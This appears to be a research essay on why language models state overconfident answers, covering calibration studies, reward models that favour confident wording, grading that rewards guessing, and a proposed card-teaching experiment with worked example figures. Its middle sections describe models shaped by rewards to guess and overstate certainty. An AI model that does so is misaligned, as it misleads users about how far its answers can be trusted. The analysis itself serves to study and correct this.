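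Other researchers have reduced the error using a pretrained model as a guide. Their measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), GPT-4o's error fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with the help of a much smaller pretrained model. For a Llama model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. Much of the overconfidence in these tests could therefore be corrected after training.

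Post-training does not always damage calibration as it did in GPT-4. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration errors than their base models across model sizes and all three ways of measuring confidence. None of these measurements covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Confidence in words

A reward model may also favour high stated confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and gave reward models pairs that differed only in that score. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

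This does not show that raters prefer high confidence scores, because preference datasets generally contain no such scores and raters seldom had the chance to rate them. The reward models may have learned to rate an assured tone highly and then done the same with high confidence scores, but the experiment did not test this.

Leng and colleagues then trained language models and compared their stated confidence with their accuracy. They wrote that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell after RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons. The table shows that model's results for direct answers to common-sense questions. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

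| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| RLHF with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% |
| The same requests with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% |

Ordinary RLHF reduced the error because the model gave more correct answers, while its stated confidence probably rose slightly. When training also included requests to state confidence, the model's stated confidence was near the maximum almost every time. For the last row, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Error fell by nearly half compared with the row above, with little change in accuracy. This is the most direct evidence here that the reward can cause stated overconfidence, because the two versions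 differed mainly in the reward model.

Yet the model was already very overconfident before RLHF. When it answered school maths problems directly, it was right 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. Neither a biased reward model nor reinforcement learning can explain that figure. Asking a model to state its confidence tests whether it can report its uncertainty, which supervised fine-tuning may never have taught it to do. A model could assign sensible probabilities to its answers and still write "9 out of 10" for nearly all of them.

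### Grading that rewards guessing

The way developers score language models may discourage the models from admitting uncertainty. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this grading. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts.

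Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so "I don't know" is better. If the chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so answering is better.

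The argument explains why a model selected for high benchmark scores would guess instead of abstaining, but not why it would call its guess 98% certain. The benchmarks ignore stated confidence, so a model could guess, add that it was only 30% sure, and get the same score. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under this grading, but they did not train models under both rules to see how much the grading matters.

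Language models can give false answers for reasons other than bad grading or biased raters. Kalai and colleagues show that even before anyone has rated its answers, a calibrated base model will make mistakes about facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

### What the raters believed

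These explanations can all be true at once. Optimisation can push answer probabilities towards certainty, right-or-wrong grading can remove "I don't know" as an answer, and the reward can be higher for confident wording. A mismatch between a rater's expectation and the model is another possible cause, but it is much harder to find in this evidence.

Suppose a rater assumes that a chatbot sounds sure only when it has good grounds, much as the card teacher took "Reds belong in Pile 1" to mean that the learner was certain. When she can't check either of two answers, she picks the one that sounds more confident. Training on her choices makes the model sound confident more often, whether or not it is right, so her assumption becomes less accurate. If she then adopts the model's claims as her own view, her next ratings will also count its guesses twice, once as the model's and again as hers.

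Another rater may know that tone doesn't prove an answer correct but dislike hedging, and someone in a hurry may pick whichever answer reads more smoothly. All three could give identical ratings, just as a biased and an unbiased user can make identical choices in Biechy and colleagues' proof. The preference datasets record which answer each person picked, and Wen and colleagues also recorded how confident people were that it was correct. Neither record includes what the rater thought the model knew or how she expected it to learn from her. None of these studies observed both a rater's mistaken expectation and the resulting model's overconfidence, so the link between them is an inference.

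## Study designs that could detect the effects

To link a teacher's mistaken expectation to a learner's overconfidence, researchers have to observe both in the same session. The card game allows this because researchers can choose what teachers hear about the learner, choose what the learner actually considers, and record its posterior after every card. The study below is a proposal, and its figures are worked examples, not results.

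### Precedents for setting an expectation

A description of the learner can be enough to set an expectation. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Rosenthal and Fode tested whether experimenters can get the results they expect from their subjects. Rosenthal later explained that 12 psychology students each taught five rats of the same strain to run a maze. Six students heard that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six heard that theirs would be poor at them for genetic reasons. The supposedly bright rats ran faster and more accurately, according to *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015). In Utne Reader's *Great Expectations*, Rosenthal attributes this to the students' warmer handling of the "bright" rats.

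The experiment varied how the rats were described, but the rats did not really differ. It could therefore show that expectations matter, but not whether a wrong expectation does more harm than a right one. The sample was also only 12 students, not 60 rats, because each description applied to a student and all five of her rats. A study with six people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large.

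A program is easier to study than a rat because it responds only to inputs that researchers can record. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had people train a program to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The program learned to predict the feedback each move would get and chose the move with the highest predicted feedback. In one experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching the program, while 30 believed they were only criticising a recording.

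The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their programs learned to play. Knox and colleagues calculated that the data favoured no difference by more than 4 to 1 on both measures. But the alternative they tested gave even odds to an effect larger than one standard deviation, so this is mainly evidence against large effects. Even so, a description that researchers think important may hardly change how people teach, which is a risk for the card study.

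### Crossing the description with the learner

In the proposed study, the teacher's rule is again that red cards go in Bin 1, blue cards in Bin 2 and green cards in either. One learner considers only the six colour rules and the other considers all 24 rules, so both can learn the teacher's rule. Each learner starts with equal probabilities for the rules it considers and updates them by Bayes' rule. Both assume that the teacher takes cards at random and tosses a coin for any card that may go in either bin.

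Before the session, the experimenter tells half of the teachers that their learner considers only colour, and the other half that it considers all four features. Half of each group get a learner that fits the description, which makes four combinations, or cells.

The description should matter because the two learners need different lessons. The teacher can make the colour-only learner certain with three cards, by putting a green card in each bin and a red or blue card in its proper bin. The four-feature learner needs at least four cards. For example, the teacher could put two red cards and a green card, all different in fill, number and shape, in Bin 1, and then a green card in Bin 2.

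The possible causes predict different patterns across the cells:

| Cause | Hears "colour only", learner considers colour | Hears "colour only", learner considers all four | Hears "all four", learner considers colour | Hears "all four", learner considers all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken expectation | Stops on time | Stops too early | Plays needless cards | Stops on time |
| Positive testing | Neglects green, stops too early | Neglects green, stops too early | Neglects green, stops too early | Neglects green, stops too early |
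| Biased reading of replies | Overrates progress | Overrates progress, ignores replies about shape | Keeps teaching shape after replies show it is irrelevant | Overrates progress |
| Learner's wrong assumption about the teacher | Overconfident if green cards always go in one bin | The same | The same | The same |

Researchers need to test all four combinations of description and learner because the four-feature learner is harder to teach. Suppose that among teachers who are told "colour only", 20% stop too early with the colour-only learner and 60% with the four-feature learner. Some of this 40-point gap may not be caused by the description. If the rates among teachers who are told "all four" are 20% and 30%, the harder learner accounts for 10 points, and the remaining 30 are the effect of the mistaken expectation. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. If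 positive testing were the only cause, the rates might be high in all four combinations, but the interaction would be close to zero.

The table separates a mistaken expectation from biased reading only if teachers see the learner's replies. A teacher who hears "colour only" and then reads "I'm unsure if the Class is Shape" has good evidence that the description is wrong, and should start teaching shape too if she reads replies without bias. If she carries on with colour, she may be biased or may not have understood what the reply implied.

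A fifth group would be told, truthfully, that half of the learners consider only colour and half consider all four features. This group would show what people do without a misleading description. Researchers could also test how people in this group update their beliefs, a test that false descriptions would spoil.

The false descriptions also raise a question of consent. Researchers could tell everyone beforehand that some descriptions are wrong, and explain afterwards which ones. This warning would weaken the teachers' expectations, so researchers should ask each teacher, straight after the description, how likely she thinks the learner is to consider only colour. If the two groups give similar answers, the study has not manipulated their expectations and can't test the effect.

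### What to measure in a session

The program should save every card, every placement, every reply and the full posterior. After every third card, it should also ask the teacher what she thinks the learner believes. These records give five measures:

- The share of examples that fit the rule, measured here by the share of red and blue cards, whose colours the rule reserves for a bin. A teacher who drew at random would average 67%. A share well above 67% suggests positive testing.
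- Relative information gain, calculated once for the real learner and once for the learner in the description.
- The error in the teacher's belief about the learner. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the learner allows three green ovals in either bin, and its posterior gives 40%, her error is 50 percentage points.
- Stopping too early, which means ending the session while the learner gives the true rule less than, say, 95%.
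- The learner's overconfidence on cards it was not taught. For each of these cards, the program records whether the learner's best answer is "Bin 1", "Bin 2" or "either", and how probable it considers that answer.

Relative information gain needs both calculations because a card can be ideal for one learner and almost useless for the other. Suppose the teacher has placed a green card in each bin, both with the same fill, number and shape, and then puts a red card with those same features in Bin 1. A colour-only learner that crosses out impossible rules goes from two rules to one. No card could do better, so the relative gain is 1. A four-feature learner of the same kind goes from eight rules to seven, while a red card with a new fill, number and shape would have left four. The relative gain is log₂(8/7), or 0.19. A teacher who scores 1 for the described learner and 0.19 for the real one is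 choosing cards well but has a false belief about the learner.

Early stopping is a fair measure only if the teacher loses something by stopping early. In the study by Callaghan and colleagues, the session resumed if a teacher tried to end it too early, and each extra card played after the learner knew the rule reduced the bonus. A teacher could therefore sensibly try to end the session just to find out whether the learner had finished. In the new study, the first attempt to end the session should be final, and the teacher's pay should depend on how well the learner then sorts new cards.

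The questions about the learner could change how people teach by reminding them to think about what it knows. Comparing these people with a small group who answer no questions until the end would show whether this happens.

### Replaying the cards

Researchers can put a program through the same training session twice, which they can't do with a rat or a student. Knox and colleagues suggested a version of this for Tetris. Some of their programs learned less well after making deliberately bad moves. This could have been because the moves gave the programs less useful examples or because people's feedback got worse. To separate the two explanations, the researchers proposed keeping the moves but replacing everyone's feedback with feedback from one fixed formula. Any remaining difference in learning would be due to the moves.

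In the card study, researchers can replay a session and change the learner or the cards. Here are three sessions with teachers who have all heard "colour only":

- The tidy teacher takes cards from the top of a shuffled deck and puts every green card in Bin 1. She places one red card and five green cards there, and three blue cards in Bin 2. Her learner considers only colour.
- The colour teacher puts a green card in each bin and a red card in Bin 1, all with the same fill, number and shape. Her learner considers all four features.
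- The red-and-blue teacher puts three red cards in Bin 1 and three blue cards in Bin 2. Her learner considers only colour.

The table gives the probability that the learner assigns to the true rule at the end of each session and each replay.

| | Tidy teacher | Colour teacher | Red-and-blue teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original session | 6% | 25% | 80% |
| Same cards, learner that fits the description | 6% | 100% | 80% |
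| Same cards, learner that knows how she places cards allowed in either bin | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| Same learner, same number of cards, best choice of cards | 100% | 67% | 100% |

In the tidy teacher's session, the only serious rival to the true rule is the green rule, under which green cards belong in Bin 1 and red cards may go in either bin. Each green card in Bin 1 doubles the odds of the green rule, because the learner thinks a coin toss might have sent the card to Bin 2 if the true rule held. The red card halves the odds. They end at 16 to 1 for the green rule, which leaves the true rule at 6%. A learner that knows the teacher always uses Bin 1 finds the cards equally likely under both rules and keeps the true rule at 50%. The wrong assumption therefore lowers the true rule's probability by 44 points. The other 50 points short of certainty are due to the teacher never putting a green card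 in Bin 2.

The colour teacher's three cards leave a four-feature learner with seven possible rules. Under the true rule, coin tosses decided two of the three placements, so the probability of those placements is 1/4. Under each of the six rival rules, coin tosses decided all three, so the probability is 1/8. The probability of the true rule is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 6 × 0.125), or 25%. The same cards would have made the learner described to the teacher certain of the true rule, so this teacher's mistake was to believe the description.

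Changing the learner does not help the red-and-blue teacher, so the problem is her choice of cards. She may have chosen them because of positive testing, or because she thought the learner already knew about green cards. Her answers to the questions during the session can help distinguish these explanations. If she said the learner was still unsure about green but kept playing red and blue, her belief about the learner was accurate and did not cause the choice.

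The best possible cards are a demanding standard, so researchers should also replay each session with random cards and coin tosses. Nine random cards would bring the tidy teacher's learner to about 89% on average, far above the 6% she achieved. Six random cards would bring the red-and-blue teacher's learner to about 77%, slightly below her 80%, so she taught this learner no worse than chance would have, even though she neglected green cards.

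Researchers must also decide in advance which of the learner's assumptions a replay will correct. The replays above correct only its assumption about how the teacher places cards that may go in either bin. If the learner also knew that the red-and-blue teacher plays only the colours her rule reserves, six cards would be more than enough to identify the rule, and the learner would reach 100%. The same session would then appear to have failed because of the learner's assumptions rather than her teaching.

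The tidy teacher's session also shows how to calculate overconfidence on new cards. Of the 72 cards she did not play, 26 are red, 22 are green and 24 are blue. The learner gives the wrong answer for every red and green card with 94% confidence, and the right answer for every blue card with 100% confidence. Its average confidence is 96%, but it is right on only 33% of the cards, so the gap is 63 percentage points. The researchers would average this gap over many sessions.

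### Can the next change of belief be predicted?

In replays, researchers test a learner whose rules they know. They can't inspect a person's rules in the same way, but they can check whether her stated beliefs change in a pattern that sound reasoning could not produce.

If a person updates by Bayes' rule and her assumptions are right, her present belief is the average of the beliefs she may hold next. If she could predict that tomorrow's evidence would make her more confident, she should already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

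Researchers should ask teachers about something that does not change during the session, such as whether the learner considers only colour. Asking whether the learner knows the rule is unsuitable, because a good teacher expects the answer to change from no to yes. The researchers should put the question to the group that heard a true description of the learner, because among teachers who heard a false one, confidence in the description should fall on average as the learner's replies contradict it, even if they all reason perfectly.

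Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this property into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure a belief's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty at a probability p as p(1 − p). For a sound Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose a teacher is initially 50% confident that the answer is "colour only", and each reply has a three-in-four chance of pointing to the correct answer. A reply that suggests "colour only" raises her confidence to 75%. If the next reply agrees, her confidence rises to 90%, and if it disagrees, her confidence returns to 50%. Augenblick and Rabin use the same numbers as an example in a 2019 draft of the paper. The last column below adds a teacher who misreads half of the replies that contradict her current view.

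| Beliefs | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference | How often, sound teacher | How often, biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 75%, 90% | 0.085 | 0.160 | −0.075 | 10 in 16 | 13 in 16 |
| 50%, 75%, 50% | 0.125 | 0 | +0.125 | 6 in 16 | 3 in 16 |

The differences average exactly zero for the sound teacher and −0.0375 for the biased teacher, because she becomes certain with too little movement in her beliefs. When each teacher's belief is at 75%, the sound teacher's next belief still averages 75%, but the biased teacher's averages 82.5%, so her next change is partly predictable.

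Neither series is suspicious by itself, since the sound teacher produces both. Augenblick and Rabin prove that one series with too little movement is never enough to reject sound updating, because some kinds of evidence usually arrive in tiny, reassuring steps. They suggest using their main test only when the total movement over all series is at least 3. The example has about 0.1 of movement per series, so it would need around 30 sessions. Longer series are better because changes that start at exactly 50% give the test no information.

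*Martingale Score* applies the same principle with a regression. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, plot each change of belief against the belief before it and take the slope of the best-fitting line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

M is zero on average for a sound Bayesian. It is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The biased teacher's belief rises by an average of 7.5 percentage points when she starts at 75% and falls by an average of 7.5 points when she starts at 25%. Her M is the difference between those changes divided by the difference between the starting beliefs, which is 0.15/0.5, or 0.30.

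He and colleagues scored six language models as they reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no instructions. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, but they did not find this relationship for decisions on papers. They had GPT-4o estimate each belief from the model's text, and its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters.

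In the card game, the program records the learner's posterior directly, so no such estimate is needed. But even perfect records don't show why a learner fails the test. Suppose the tidy teacher from the start, who puts every red card in Bin 1, teaches a learner that assumes she tosses a coin. Over five red cards, its probability for the red rule goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The movement is 0.057 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.221, so the learner has moved only about a quarter as much as it should. With many equally tidy teachers, it would go through the same series every time and clearly fail the test, even though its only mistake was assuming that the teachers toss a coin.

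In the simple cases that Augenblick and Rabin analyse, people change their beliefs too little if they overweight their existing belief, which is how the paper models confirmation bias, but also if they underweight every new signal. They change their beliefs too much if they neglect what they already knew or overreact to new signals. Which mistake they make may depend on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Changing how informative the learner's replies are could therefore change the result even if confirmation bias stayed the same.

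A teacher who overreacts to every reply and also misreads contrary ones might pass the test, because the two errors can cancel out. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found that beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found more than five times as much movement as fall in uncertainty in a survey of wage expectations, and its simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

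Careless answers also add movement. If each answer differs from the teacher's real belief by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error adds about 0.02 for each change, or 0.04 over two changes. That would hide the biased teacher's deficit of 0.0375 and reduce her Martingale Score from 0.30 to about 0.12. Asking some questions twice within a few seconds would help researchers estimate the size of these errors.

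### Hiding replies and showing real failures

When a teacher sees "I think the Class is Color" and then says that the learner probably believes this, she may have learned from the reply or may just be repeating it. To measure anchoring, researchers should hide the replies from a randomly chosen half of the teachers in each cell. They need this comparison because, in the product-review study by Daee and colleagues, people's answers partly agreed with the machine's estimates even when people couldn't see those estimates.

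Hiding replies removes useful information as well as a possible anchor. If teachers who see replies estimate the learner's beliefs more accurately, the replies have informed them. Anchoring is a better explanation if their estimates move towards the confidence stated in a reply even when they have reason to discount it. Researchers could test this by sometimes showing a reply from several cards earlier, labelled as out of date. Teachers who know what the learner has seen since then should adjust for it, but will adjust too little if they are anchored.

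A yoked control can show whether choosing the cards affects how people read the replies. Knox and colleagues used one in their second Tetris experiment. Some programs made worse moves when their teacher gave less feedback, and each was paired with another that misbehaved in the same pattern whatever its own teacher did. In the card study, each teacher could be paired with an observer who sees the same cards and replies and answers the same questions, but doesn't choose the cards. If teachers overrate the learner more than their observers do, choosing the cards probably makes them read the replies more favourably.

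The study could also show teachers evidence of failure. In simulations, Biechy and colleagues identified strongly biased users by making a favoured option fail repeatedly, but they oppose fabricating outcomes for real people. The card study would not need to fabricate failures, because the program can search the posterior for a card that the learner would sort wrongly and have the learner sort it in front of the teacher. Teachers would agree to such tests in advance and know that the program picks difficult cards.

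One real failure is strong evidence that the learner doesn't know the rule, because a learner that knows it never sorts a card wrongly, even when the program has searched for a difficult one. A teacher who then says that the learner knows the rule, without teaching it anything more, has either ignored the failure or dismissed it as a slip. The instructions should therefore say that the learner always answers according to its current beliefs, and a short quiz should check that teachers understood this.

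### Testing the analysis on simulated teachers

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should run a recovery test, in which they apply the whole analysis to simulated teachers whose faults they know. They would program one kind of teacher to believe the description, another to prefer red and blue cards, another to misread contrary replies, and another to put green cards in one bin. If the analysis misidentifies the faults of many simulated teachers, it will do no better with people.

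Biechy and colleagues' classifiers failed such a test because they were given only the simulated users' choices, which are not enough to detect a fixed distortion. In the card study, the researchers also record the replies and the teacher's beliefs, but they would still need to check that these additional data are enough to tell the faults apart.

The simulations should include teachers whose behaviour the analysis was not designed for. Sugawara and Katahira found that a habit of repeating earlier choices could look like biased learning, and a teacher who repeats her last colour out of habit could look like a positive tester. Real teachers may also have two faults at once. If the analysis must assign one cause to every teacher, it will misclassify some of them however many cards they play, so it should be able to report a mixture or no clear cause.

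A teacher who finishes in four cards gives researchers little information about her habits. Researchers could learn more by having each person teach several rules, but people might then learn how the program works and lose the expectation that the study gave them. The simulations can show how many sessions the analysis needs, which would help researchers decide whether to take that risk.

### How many teachers the study needs

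Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, using a 5% threshold for significance. For an effect of d standard deviations, the approximate number of people is

one group, measured twice: n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

two separate groups: n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) requires 31 people in the first design and 63 per group in the second, or 34 and 64 after a correction for small samples. When the same people take part in both conditions, d is measured in standard deviations of each person's difference between conditions. If people's results in the two conditions are only weakly related, these differences vary more and the study needs more people.

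By this standard, Callaghan and colleagues' 30 participants were enough to detect an effect of about 0.53, and the 27 and 30 people in Knox and colleagues' first experiment were enough to detect one of about 0.76. Neither study would reliably detect a small effect.

Testing the interaction takes a larger sample because it combines the random errors of four averages instead of two. Suppose the mistaken expectation makes teachers half a standard deviation worse when they hear "colour only" but the learner considers all four features, and has no effect in the other cells. With different people in every cell, the study needs about 126 in each, or roughly 500 in total, compared with 128 in total for a comparison of two groups. If the effect is half as large, the study needs about 2,000. Hiding the replies from half of the teachers adds another interaction, and testing it properly would take still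 more people.

A smaller study could have each person teach both learners after hearing a single description. Researchers would calculate one difference score per person and test the interaction by comparing these scores between the two description groups. Sixty-four people per group are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in those scores. But this design works only if the learners' replies are hidden, since otherwise people may notice that one learner contradicts the description before they teach the other. Researchers should also vary the order of the learners and check whether the first session alone gives a similar result.

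### What would remain uncertain

The crossed design can show that a description changes how people teach, but the description may change more than their expectations. People who hear that a learner considers all four features may think it is cleverer, trust it more or make more effort. Asking them what the learner considers would not reveal these effects, and they may not report their trust and effort accurately if asked. The design also gives teachers an expectation they might not otherwise have had, so it can't show how often people make this mistake outside the laboratory.

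Replays hold the cards fixed, but a real teacher would have reacted to different replies. If the colour teacher had worked with a learner that fitted the description, she might have played different cards from the second one onwards. The replay correctly calculates what that learner would conclude from these cards, but not how the session would have gone. Only the cells with real teachers can show how sessions would have gone, and only on average.

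The belief test can reveal a fault in updating or in the assumptions behind it, but passing does not guarantee that either is sound. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores some of the evidence can still pass, because her beliefs match those of someone who reasons soundly but never saw that evidence. For example, a teacher who never looks at replies about shape could pass, even though her neglect may be the confirmation bias that the researchers are looking for. They could detect it by recording where she looks or by asking her to repeat the last reply.

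Hiding the learner's replies can show whether seeing its guesses changes people's judgements, and comparing teachers with yoked observers can show whether choosing its lessons does. Neither design can show whether the cause is a wish to have taught well, anchoring, or a belief that machines state only what they know. Observing teachers when the learner really fails separates those who respond to contrary evidence from those who don't, but a teacher who carries on despite the failures may be tired or may want to finish. Recovery tests cover only the faults researchers thought to simulate.
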